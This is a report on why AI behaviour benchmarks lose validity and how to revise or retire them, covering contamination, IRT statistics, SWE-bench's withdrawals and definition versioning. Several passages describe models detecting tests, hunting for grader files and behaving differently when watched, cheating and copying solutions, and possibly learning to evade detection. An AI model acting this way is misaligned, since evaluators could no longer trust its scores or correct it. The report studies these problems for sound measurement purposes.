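Contamination usually begins when someone publishes test items and developers collect them along with the rest of the web. A model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Wohnig and colleagues cite audits that found over 45% overlap between training data and some question-answering benchmarks, and an experiment in which GPT-4 guessed a hidden answer option on a well-known exam 57% of the time. These figures concern older models and capability tests. Contamination was still a problem in 2026, when it was one reason OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. Outsiders find contamination hard to detect because they rarely know everything in a model's training data.

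A model can learn from published prompts and discussions of them what a test looks like and what kind of reply the testers approve of, even though most behaviour tests have no answer key to memorise. For example, it might learn to defend its answer when a user writes "Are you sure?", a common test prompt, but still give in when a user objects in less familiar words. Its score would then be higher than its behaviour with real users justifies.

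A developer can also fit a model to a test without seeing the items, by running the test repeatedly and keeping whichever changes raise the score. This may have happened to the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that tests reasoning. Its organisers kept the items secret, but four years of competitions allowed about 10,000 evaluations, and they suspect that entrants' systems have become overfitted to the test. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) discusses this case and a faster route to a misleading score. If developers had AILuminate's AI judge, they could use it to block every reply that it would mark unsafe. They would immediately get a perfect score, even where the judge was wrong, so MLCommons does not release the judge.

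Training towards a metric can improve the behaviour it measures. If a developer trains a model to defend correct answers and the model also defends them with real users, the metric has served its purpose. A metric becomes misleading when the score improves more than the behaviour does.

McGregor and colleagues rated how well 26 benchmarks are protected against this kind of decay. Their system, BenchRisk, gives each benchmark a longevity score from 0 to 100, along with scores for four other aspects of reliability. The raters start from a list of ways a benchmark can fail and give each one a severity between 0 and 1. They assume each failure is certain unless the benchmark's maintainers have taken a precaution against it, in which case they estimate how much the precaution helps.

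One longevity risk is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, which has a severity of 0.8. BenchRisk's experts estimate that restricting these runs cuts the likelihood by 70%. The remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the benchmark earns 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up the points for the longevity risks and rescales the total, so that 100 would mean the maintainers had dealt with every known risk.

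AILuminate has the highest longevity score, at 75, followed by the private version of ARC-AGI at 52. No other benchmark scores above 28. The median is 5.5, and six benchmarks score zero. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the goals of academic researchers, who usually publish their data so that others can repeat their work. This is a problem for a transparency standard, because openness lets critics find faults in a test but also shortens its useful life. Maintainers could publish all the definitions and a sample of the items, but keep most items private.

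BenchRisk shares authors with AILuminate, as the BenchRisk paper discloses. It also shares authors with two other benchmarks on the list, the social bias test BBQ and version 0.5 of AILuminate, but their longevity scores are only 0 and 21, so a shared author did not guarantee a good result. The list of risks may introduce a less obvious bias, because McGregor and colleagues drew up the first entries while working on the two MLCommons benchmarks. They acknowledge that this may favour the benchmarks they examined early.

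The longevity score measures a benchmark's precautions, not how long it has lasted. McGregor and colleagues compared the scores with how quickly models had caught up with people on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private ARC-AGI test, as its score would suggest, but they say seven benchmarks are far too few to draw conclusions from. AILuminate's score of 75 is therefore an expert judgement that it has good defences, and maintainers can't use it to predict when they will need to replace the items.

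### Models that recognise a test

Keeping test items secret does not help if a model can tell that it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied this during an experimental training run. The share of test runs in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, describes models reasoning about what "the grader" wanted and searching for files with names such as "grader.py". OpenAI later reported that reasoning of this kind had increased in o3 and newer models during training meant to improve their capabilities.

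Awareness of being tested matters for behaviour scores if it changes what models do. Hobbhahn's summary reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test, and decreased when they added it. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) describes a similar pattern in refusals, found by Aranguri and Bloom (2026). On a set of safety tests, models mentioned that they might be in an evaluation in about 3–6% of runs, and in those runs they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often.

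At those rates, the effect on an average score is small. If 6% of runs show awareness and the refusal rate is 18 points higher in those runs, awareness raises the overall refusal rate by about one point. If awareness rose to 20.6% and the gap stayed the same, the increase would be nearly four points. A developer could then report that its new model refused more harmful requests even if the model treated real users exactly as the old one did. This is only an illustration, because the two sets of figures come from different models and tests. Some of the gap could also arise because the most blatant requests both look like tests and are easy to refuse.

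Testers may also miss a model's awareness of being tested if the model doesn't express it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this awareness inside six open models. They recorded how each model's internal activity differed within 16 pairs of prompts, which varied only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. They then tested whether this difference could separate honesty-benchmark prompts from real users' messages. At the best point in each model, it ranked a benchmark prompt as more test-like than a real message over 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But an AI judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses, and the internal signal poorly predicted which responses would mention a test.

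The benchmark prompts also differed from the real messages in topic, style and length, so the internal signal may partly reflect those differences. Heidari and colleagues did not show that the models behaved worse when they thought nobody was testing them. But their results suggest that testers can't rule out awareness just because a model never mentions it.

Researchers still disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Heidari and colleagues cite one 2026 paper titled *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* and another titled *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*. The effect may depend on the model and the wording. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models and made 140 comparisons between different framings of harmful requests.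 Only 21 comparisons showed a statistically significant effect, but in some of those, models complied up to 30 percentage points more often. Presenting a request as hypothetical also reduced outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points, so a test-like setting can make a model look less safe as well as safer. Nayan and colleagues conclude that no single awareness score can show how far to trust a safety result.

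In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often, according to an Anthropic system card cited by Heidari and colleagues. A behavioural standard could require developers to publish the rate of such mentions next to each score. That would be useful, but a low rate would be weak evidence that a model hadn't recognised the tests, especially if its developers had trained it not to mention them.

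### Changes around the model

Companies keep adding memory, tools, longer conversations and new standing instructions to the products their models run in. A metric designed for single replies may then measure behaviour in a situation few users encounter.

Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of extra turns. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with 100 of each. Jittham ran every model in four conditions:

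- The model gave one answer, with no follow-up.
- The user asked, "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer."
- The user said that the model was wrong and asserted the opposite of its answer.
- The model listed reasons for and against its answer before giving a final one.

The models changed 4–11% of their answers when the user asked if they were sure, and 15.5–34% when the user contradicted them. All six models were less accurate after contradiction, averaging 54.2% compared with 60.4% with a single answer.

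The size of the effect is less certain, because some of the published figures are inconsistent. Jittham reports that, under contradiction, models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 19.4% of cases and from wrong to right in about 6%. Accuracy should have fallen by about 13 points, not six, unless the first answers in that condition were unusually accurate. Jittham also states that contradiction raised the share of reviews that models called genuine by 12.8 points on average, but the results for the individual models average 11.2. The study tested older models, such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and its "scaffolding" consisted of extra turns without tools. The study therefore provides little evidence about how sycophantic current agents are on long tasks.

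Standing instructions can have an even larger effect. Keough ran every prompt without instructions, with a short instruction to put truth before agreement, and with a longer procedure for checking the user's claims. The average sycophancy score was 2.21 without instructions, 1.16 with the short one and 1.42 with the longer one. The scale's minimum is 1, so the short instruction removed most of the measured sycophancy. If a developer used it in the test but not in the product, the published score would greatly understate the product's sycophancy.

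Instructions can also hide differences between models. Keough found that, without instructions, Gemini 2.5 models challenged users who demanded praise 29 percentage points less often than Gemini 2.0 models did. Across all three conditions combined, the difference was about 10 points. A standard that let developers choose the instructions could therefore have missed most of the decline.

### Telling a change in behaviour from a change in the test

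Suppose a developer reports that sycophancy has fallen from 12% to 6% between two models. The new model may flatter people less, but any of the problems above could also have lowered the score. Testers need further observations to tell these explanations apart.

| Observation | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The old model, rerun unchanged, no longer gets its old score | The items, harness or judge changed |
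| The current judge gives different marks to stored old responses | The judge or the way it applies the rubric changed |
| The new model does much better on published items than on equally difficult new ones | Contamination, or training towards the test |
| The score changes when testers make the same situation look less like a test | Evaluation awareness |
| The result depends heavily on how testers count a new kind of response | The scoring rules don't cover that behaviour |
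| The improvement also appears with new items, other judges and real users | The model's behaviour changed |

Testers need to repeat these checks often enough to rule out chance, and no single check is sufficient. For example, if an old model gets the same score as before, that suggests the test is stable. But a new model may have learned to recognise the test, in which case its score no longer predicts how it behaves in use.

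In Keough's comparison of three Gemini generations, the average sycophancy score without special instructions was 1.90 for the Gemini 2.0 models, 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 and 2.01 for Gemini 3.0. The study used the same prompts and rubric for all three, so a change in either could not explain the rise and fall. The main remaining worry was that the judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the tested models and had the lowest sycophancy score of all.

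To check the judge, Keough had a model from another company, DeepSeek V3, mark some of the same responses. The Gemini judge gave higher sycophancy scores than DeepSeek by 0.56 points for Gemini 2.0, 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 and, in the batch of responses that covered all three generations, 0.51 for Gemini 3.0. Combining that batch with another collected at a different time reduced the Gemini 3.0 difference to 0.19, which made it look as if the judge had become more lenient towards its own generation.

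A real change in the models' behaviour is therefore the most likely explanation for the rise in Gemini 2.5, at least on these prompts. The evidence has limits. An AI model wrote most of the prompts, and the five human raters were the author, three relatives and one other person. The software could also switch to a different judge when it reached a usage limit, and it didn't record which judge marked each response. Keough found no sign of a switch in the scores but could not rule one out. A standard could prevent this uncertainty by requiring developers to log the judge's exact version with every mark.

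Even with careful records, it may be unclear what an improvement means. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR says it could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR believes testers can't resolve this with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

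## What should trigger a revision or a retirement?

The maintainers of a standard can't recheck every metric each time a developer releases a model, so they need rules for when to review one. A review could start on a fixed date, when measurements show that a metric has stopped working well, or after an event such as an incident or a newly observed behaviour. A trigger should not change the standard automatically, because the right response may be to repair some items, replace the metric or leave it alone.

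### Fixed dates

Publishers of psychological tests have long had to decide when a test is out of date. According to the publisher Pearson, IQ scores in the US population shift by about three points in ten years, so comparisons with an old sample gradually become misleading. PAR, another publisher, says in *When should a test be updated or revised* (2021) that personality tests need updating less often because their content stays more constant. A single timetable would therefore update IQ tests too rarely or personality tests more often than necessary. Under the American testing standards of 2014, which Pearson quotes, publishers need not withdraw a useful test just because it is old, but they must watch for changes that could make it less valid.

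Age is also a poor guide for AI benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks, mostly of capability, and found that 29 were highly saturated. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. Maintainers who waited two years to review each benchmark would have been late for many of them, and replacing every benchmark after five years would have discarded many that could still separate the best models.

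A yearly review is still useful because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a fault. It would at least reveal that a metric's maintainers had abandoned it. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues), a framework for rating benchmarks, gives credit if someone has checked within the past year that the code still works. But developers release new models every few months, so a metric that fails soon after its yearly review could produce misleading scores for several releases.

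### Measuring decline with item response theory

Maintainers can look for decline directly by checking how well each test item distinguishes between models. The usual tool is item response theory, a statistical framework that test makers use for exams such as the SAT. It was designed to measure ability, but *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes also using it to measure dispositions, such as a model's tendency to change a correct answer under social pressure.

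In the two-parameter version of the theory, the probability that a model passes an item is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where exp is the exponential function and:

- θ (theta) is the model's position on the trait. In a sycophancy test where passing means not being sycophantic, a higher θ means a less sycophantic model. Testers usually set the scale so that the average model is at about 0 and the standard deviation is about 1.
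- b is the item's difficulty, the value of θ at which a model has a 50% chance of passing.
- a is the item's discrimination, which determines how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point.

Testers estimate these values from a grid that shows which models passed which items. They can then calculate an item's information, which is how much one response to it helps to pin down a model's θ:

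information = a²P(1 − P)

Information is highest when P is 0.5. If a model is almost certain to pass, seeing it pass tells testers very little.

Suppose a test item in which a user doubts a model's correct answer has a = 1.5 and b = 0. The table shows how much testers learn from this item as models improve. The last column gives the standard error of θ, a measure of its uncertainty, for a test of 100 such items. The standard error equals 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

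| Model's position (θ) | Chance of passing (P) | Information from one item | Standard error with 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.02 | 0.64 |

Testers would need about 23 times as many of these items to measure a model at θ = 3 as precisely as one at θ = 0. They could instead write harder items. An item with the same discrimination and a difficulty of 3 would again provide 0.56 units of information about the model at θ = 3.

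A standard could require a review when the standard error for the newest models exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 0.3, for example, these 100 items would be due for review when models reached about θ = 2.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of rule can work better than one based on raw scores. On a set of 1,000 hostile prompts from Anthropic, the test still separated models whose raw scores made it look saturated. Of the 77 models, 67 responded safely more than 95% of the time, but their estimated safety (θ) ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A model that scored 0.957 gave about 43 unsafe responses, while one that scored 0.999 gave one. The order of the very best models is less certain, because it depends on a handful of failures.

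Item response theory requires each item's results from many models, which developers often don't publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for making such releases standard. For private items, developers or testers could send the results to the maintainers without publishing the prompts.

Even with this data, the estimates can be unstable. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. They split the language models into two halves and estimated the items' properties separately in each. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the 25 items that discriminated best in one half kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination in the other. A statistical correction that discourages extreme estimates raised this to 76%. Jiang,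 Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested 18,000 simulated conditions and also found that item estimates can be unreliable when there are few models or when their abilities are unevenly spread. A standard with only a dozen current models to compare could easily have both problems, so its maintainers shouldn't retire an item because of one low estimate.

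Maintainers also need to analyse different behaviours separately. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single safety trait explained only 47% of the variation between models across their eight benchmarks, while three traits explained 77%. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that looked harmful. If maintainers put both kinds of item on one "safety" scale, a good item could appear faulty.

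Maintainers who have only overall scores can use Akhtar and colleagues' cruder index. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. It approaches 1 as the models become harder to tell apart, and Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation.

The saturation index from Akhtar and colleagues depends heavily on how they calculate uncertainty. To prevent large benchmarks from dominating, they use the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 91% on a test of 400 items. The index is then 0.78, which is high, but it would be 0.007, which is very low, if they used all 400 items. When they switched to the full number of items for their own benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the benchmarks'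 order changed little. The index can therefore help maintainers choose which metric to review first, but it would make a poor automatic cut-off.

A high index doesn't show that models have mastered a task, either. Top models may have similar scores well below the test's limit, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. If five chatbots all flatter users in 40% of their responses, the test can't rank them, but the behaviour is still a problem.

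### Items that every model passes

An item that every current model passes cannot show how those models differ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items before their analysis, which makes sense for a study of those differences. But a standard must also detect dangerous behaviour in future models. Even if every current model refuses to help a user groom a child, maintainers should keep testing for that behaviour, because they would need to know immediately if a new model complied.

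The item in the table also shows why low information alone doesn't justify retirement. It provides little information about models at θ = 3, but it would be most useful again if a new model fell back to θ = 0. Keough's comparison of Gemini models found this kind of reversal, with sycophancy rising in one generation and falling in the next.

Maintainers could move these items out of the main score and into a small set of regression tests, which check that an old problem has not returned. They would need to run the whole set on every new model. Adaptive testing, which chooses each item according to a model's earlier answers, would not be a safe substitute. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptive items could approximate the full score on several benchmarks, at 1–3% of the cost. But the method chooses the items most informative about each model, so it would tend to skip those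 that nearly every model passes.

### Incidents and new behaviours

Item statistics can't reveal a behaviour that none of the standard's items test. They can also look normal if the rubric misses the same problem in every model. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update, and METR had to read GPT-5.6 Sol's runs to discover how it had cheated. A standard therefore needs a way for users, developers and outside researchers to trigger a review by reporting what they have seen.

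One report may describe a fluke, so maintainers should first try to reproduce the behaviour and check whether existing items elicit it. If they do but the judge misses it, the rubric or judge needs revision. If no item gives the model a chance to show the behaviour, maintainers need new items and perhaps a wider construct.

Maintainers who waited for incidents would act only after harm had occurred. They would also miss gradual decline, because no single release may look alarming. They would hear more about dramatic failures than about common but mild ones. For example, mild flattery in millions of conversations may never produce an incident report. A workable standard would therefore use all three triggers: checks of item statistics after each major release, immediate reviews of credible reports, and a yearly review of any metric not already reviewed for either of those reasons.

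### MLCommons' plan for renewing prompts

MLCommons intends to make measured decline the main trigger for updating AILuminate, through a system it calls Continuous Prompt Stewardship. The plan works as a cycle:

1. MLCommons calculates statistics for each prompt, drawing on item response theory. It looks for prompts that no longer separate models, that produce scores near the limit, or that largely duplicate other prompts.
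2. It retires the prompts that have stopped working and replaces them from a private reserve.
3. It recalculates the balance of the whole collection, including coverage of the 12 hazard categories, the range of difficulty and the variety of language. Any gap becomes a specification for the next round of writing.
4. Staff, volunteers from member organisations, approved members of the public and hired specialists write new prompts. Contributors must qualify first, and each prompt has a record of who wrote it, when, how and why.
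5. Qualified people review the cases that the AI judge can't settle, and MLCommons tracks how much of the collection human reviewers have validated in each category.

Rebalancing matters because retiring prompts one at a time could empty a category. If models became very good at refusing hateful requests, for example, the statistics might flag most of the hate prompts at once. Rebalancing would then require new ones. But MLCommons doesn't say whether it would keep some of the old prompts as regression tests.

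Much of the system is still only a plan. AILuminate already has reserve prompts and private testing, and MLCommons has agreements with AI providers that let it send harmful prompts without triggering their abuse controls. In version 1.0, contracted suppliers wrote the prompts, and human review happened only as needed. MLCommons plans to change this arrangement by adding rotation based on item statistics, rebalancing, open contribution and systematic human review. It said it was building the first working components "throughout 2026", but did not specify which would come first. It also promised a paper with the full selection criteria, which does not appear to have been published by October 2026. Until it is, outsiders can't check how large a decline would lead MLCommons to retire a prompt.

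### Criteria and procedure for deprecation

MLCommons' plan mainly concerns individual prompts. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes seven criteria for decisions about whole benchmarks. The sycophancy examples in the table are illustrations.

| Criterion | Meaning | Example in a sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are so near the limit that further gains reveal little | Every current model passes at least 99% of items |
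| Contamination | Models have memorised test material | Models recognise the published prompts |
| Statistical bias | An unbalanced set of items rewards a shortcut | The user is wrong in 90% of items, so a model that always disagrees does well |
| High annotation error rate | Too many labels or answers are wrong | Many of the "correct" medical answers are mistaken |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters or models have effectively solved it | The items imitate a product that nobody uses any more |
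| Invalidated assumptions | A simplification behind the test no longer holds | The judge reads only the conversation, but the model also edits files |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed | People now expect "sycophancy" to include agreement with delusions |

San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical thresholds. They compare the criteria to case law, in which precedents build up over time. This flexibility is sensible when evidence is scarce, but it also lets developers defend a metric because it makes their models look good, and the paper itself describes their incentive to do so. A standard could set thresholds that trigger a review and still leave the outcome to judgement.

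The procedure has three phases. In the assessment phase, maintainers regularly examine scores, published criticism and user feedback, then decide whether to deprecate all or part of the benchmark. Partial deprecation keeps the sound parts and repairs or removes the rest, which suits problems such as leaked items or an unbalanced sample. Obsolete tasks and invalidated assumptions usually require full deprecation, because correcting individual items would not help. For annotation errors, the choice depends on how common they are.

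In the reporting phase, maintainers identify the affected version and publish the reasons and evidence for the decision, a timetable, any alternatives, and advice on interpreting past results. They also explain how researchers can still use the old benchmark for purposes such as archiving. In the notification phase, they announce the decision where they published the benchmark, mark it clearly in catalogues, and directly contact users whose evaluations depend on the benchmark. Notices can follow a regular schedule, but notice of a critical vulnerability should be immediate.

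San Joaquin and colleagues would also let outside bodies deprecate a benchmark, for example if its developers had run out of money and stopped responding. People who disagree with such a decision need a way to appeal, with at least a named contact, a deadline for an answer and the option of proposing partial deprecation. In one hypothetical case, a safety institute urgently deprecates a university group's test of whether models can help synthesise dangerous chemicals. The group appeals and offers to fix the test, which doesn't delay the deprecation warning. The institute specifies the improvements it wants and later directs users to the upgraded version.

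### Two withdrawals of a coding test

OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench shows how these criteria apply in practice, although the benchmark measures capability rather than behaviour. SWE-bench gives a model a problem from a real software project and runs hidden tests on its solution. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems and select 500 for a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified. In a partly fictional deprecation report, San Joaquin and colleagues gave users of the original benchmark until November 2025 to switch to Verified. OpenAI abandoned Verified three months after that date.

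OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two warning signs. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious faults in 59.4%. One problem's tests required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned, so many correct solutions would fail.

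Verified had a high annotation error rate by San Joaquin and colleagues' criteria. Its faulty problems may have caused the plateau in scores that looked like saturation. The audit's result implies about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best model's 80.9%. Simply adding harder problems would have left the faulty ones in place.

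SWE-bench Verified was also contaminated. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce exact details of some problems or their solutions. Removing the 82 faulty problems would not have fixed the contamination, so retiring the whole benchmark was reasonable. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified, published its evidence and recommended SWE-bench Pro as an alternative. It did not set a transition period or offer a way to appeal.

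In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated the true share at about 30%. Some tests were too strict, others let incomplete solutions pass, and some instructions omitted requirements or misled the model.

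Pro's scores had not plateaued, with the pass rate of leading models rising from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the model with the top score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes would have come from tests that were too lenient, and others perhaps from guessing unstated requirements, remembering them, or copying solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

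### What to require of a replacement

In February OpenAI checked Pro for contamination and found less of it than in Verified. It reported no similar audit of whether Pro's tests accepted correct solutions, even though that was its other main complaint about Verified. Both benchmarks took their tasks from the histories of real software projects, where developers write tests to check one particular change, not to accept every valid solution. OpenAI should therefore have expected similar faults in Pro's tests.

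A retirement procedure should require checking the replacement for every fault that led to the old metric's withdrawal. This audit can be small. If 30% of Pro's tasks were broken, a random sample of 50 would have contained about 15 broken ones. With the margin of error, the estimate would have ranged from roughly 17% to 43%, but even 17% would have been a reason to delay the recommendation.

The audit sample should include items that models pass. The audit of Verified covered only problems that o3 struggled with, so it was unlikely to find tests that accepted bad solutions. In the audit of Pro, human reviewers chose such lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The equivalent in a behaviour test is a sycophantic response that the judge marks as acceptable, which auditors would miss if they read only the responses marked as sycophantic.

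A replacement also needs maintainers who respond to criticism. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro. The discussion includes an independent audit of the full benchmark, which found that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable. The auditor reported the problems to the maintainers and received no reply. Meanwhile, others were putting work into Pro. The Center for AI Safety, for example, built a test setup for it, fixed problems in the underlying software and added the results to its public dashboard. A public comment period before the recommendation could have revealed objections before more people came to depend on the test.

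A replacement benchmark should include rules for its own retirement. Akhtar et al. and San Joaquin et al. both recommend writing these rules when designing a benchmark, before anyone knows which developers would benefit from keeping it. Maintainers should also archive the old benchmark's items, code and documentation, and run both versions for a time so that users can compare the results.

Sometimes no replacement will be good enough. When OpenAI withdrew its support for Pro, it called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks instead of recommending an existing one. That left a gap, but it was better than endorsing a third test without a proper audit. Maintainers should warn users about a faulty metric as soon as they have good evidence, even if they have no replacement. For a dangerous behaviour, they could keep running the old test and publish its failures, while telling users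 that a good score no longer shows that a model is safe.

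## How can categories and definitions change without losing their meaning?

When maintainers repair or replace a metric, they often also have to change the categories behind it. The main danger is that a name stays in use after its meaning has changed. For example, if a standard widened "sycophancy" to include agreement with delusions, a reader who didn't know this could mistake the effect of the new definition for a change in the models.

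Maintainers could avoid this by never changing the categories, but that would suit a behavioural standard less well than an image-recognition challenge, because new models can show behaviours that nobody had thought to define. PASCAL VOC, a yearly image-recognition challenge that ran from 2005 to 2012, used the same 20 categories for most of that time. In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) say that steady categories and rules let researchers track progress cleanly, but they also list the small number of categories as a limitation of the challenge.

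### Permanent identifiers and dated definitions

Version control for a vocabulary starts by separating a category from its name. Each category gets an identifier that never changes, and the maintainers keep everything else about it in a dated entry. An entry in a behavioural standard might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | B-0017 |
| Name | Answer reversal |
| Definition | The model gives up a correct answer after the user objects without offering a new reason |
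| In force from | 1 March 2027 |
| Status | Active |
| Parent category | B-0004 (sycophancy) |
| Earlier wordings | One, in force until 28 February 2027, with the reason for the change |

The identifier is deliberately meaningless because one like "SYC-2" would become misleading if the maintainers moved answer reversal from sycophancy to another category, such as honesty.

Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades, because patients' records outlast the vocabularies used to write them. *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (Cimino, 1998) brought together the requirements that researchers had begun to agree on. They include identifiers without built-in meaning and "concept permanence", which means that an identifier keeps its meaning for good, even if the concept's preferred name changes or people stop using the concept.

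Doctors once diagnosed some patients with "non-A, non-B hepatitis". Most of these patients turned out to have hepatitis C, but some had other conditions. Renaming the old code "hepatitis C" would give every patient a diagnosis that no doctor had made. Hepatitis C needs a new code, and the old code should stay in the old records. Similarly, if maintainers decide that sycophancy includes agreement with delusions, they shouldn't attach the new definition to the old identifier, because nobody checked the earlier models for that behaviour.

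Cimino's list also includes "graceful evolution", which means a vocabulary can change without making existing data unusable or leaving users to guess what changed. A behavioural standard could meet this requirement with a public change log. Each entry would give the affected identifiers, the old and new wording, the date, the reason and the expected effect on scores.

Retired categories should stay in the vocabulary. *Global agricultural concept space*, which describes a shared vocabulary for agriculture, lets maintainers mark a concept as deprecated but not delete it outright, so that services which update rarely keep working. The names of retired categories shouldn't be reused either. If a standard retired "overvalidation" in 2027 and used the word for a different behaviour in 2029, anyone who searched old system cards for it would find results that looked comparable to new ones but weren't.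 Identifiers alone wouldn't prevent this mistake, since people usually quote the name.

Cimino also rejects categories for cases "not elsewhere classified". A category such as "other sycophancy" changes its meaning whenever the maintainers add another one. If they created a category for agreement with delusions, those cases would move out of "other sycophancy", and its rate would fall even if models behaved as before. It is better to keep unclassified responses in a queue for review and not publish their rate as a metric.

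These requirements have a long record of use. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* calls Cimino's 12 requirements foundational for clinical vocabularies. The editorial guide for SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary for health records, still explains how it meets each one, including the rule that a code must have exactly one meaning (SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies*, based on the guide of January 2026). This is good evidence that a large vocabulary can meet these requirements, but weaker evidence about AI behaviour, where meanings are less settled. Even in medicine, people have disputed what a term should stand for. *In defense of the Desiderata* (Cimino, 2005) answered a critic who wanted terms to be based on what exists in reality rather than on concepts. Laboratory tests can detect a hepatitis virus but can't determine where politeness ends and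 flattery begins, so a permanent identifier for flattery can only preserve the boundary its maintainers chose.

### Major, minor and patch versions

The standard as a whole also needs a version number. Software developers often use three-part numbers such as 2.1.3. They raise the first part (major) when a change breaks compatibility, the second (minor) when they add something compatible, and the third (patch) when they fix a fault. A test could use the same scheme if its maintainers define compatibility by a change's effect on scores. The following version is a suggestion and appears to be untried in behavioural standards.

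| Version change | When to use it | Example | Old and new scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (1.0.0 to 1.0.1) | No response could receive a different mark | Correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation | Comparable |
| Minor (1.0 to 1.1) | The standard gains a metric and the existing ones stay the same | A separate score for flattery in a coding agent's progress reports | Comparable for the existing metrics |
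| Major (1.1 to 2.0) | An unchanged model could receive a different score | The rubric for sycophancy starts to include agreement with delusions | Not directly comparable |

Software developers normally release a bug fix as a patch. In this scheme, fixing a faulty test item counts as a major change, even if it alters only one word, because some models may gain or lose points. Adding a metric can also be a major change. If the maintainers include the new flattery score in an overall average, every model's average may change.

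Applied strictly, this rule would produce frequent major versions. A test that replaced some of its prompts every month would reach version 13 within a year, even if its definitions stayed the same. Readers would soon stop paying attention to the number. Versioning the parts separately avoids this problem.

### Separate labels for items, rubric, judge and harness

A published score could carry a label such as "definition B-0017, items 2027-06, rubric 1.2, judge o3-2504, harness 3.0". If the score changed between system cards and only the judge in the label differed, testers would know to regrade the stored responses with the old judge before drawing conclusions about the model.

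The judge's part of that label follows a convention from *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026). ROSE is a capability metric for models that turn questions into SQL, the language of database queries. An AI judge first decides whether a query answers the user's question, then uses the benchmark's reference query to challenge that verdict. Pei and colleagues attach the judge's name and release month to every score, so "o3-2504" means OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

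Their results show why the tag is necessary. They compared three judges with human experts on 585 queries, using the same metric each time. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with experts (kappa) | Queries judged as the experts did |
|---|---|---|
| o3-2504 | 0.80 | 92% |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro-2506 | 0.70 | 87% |
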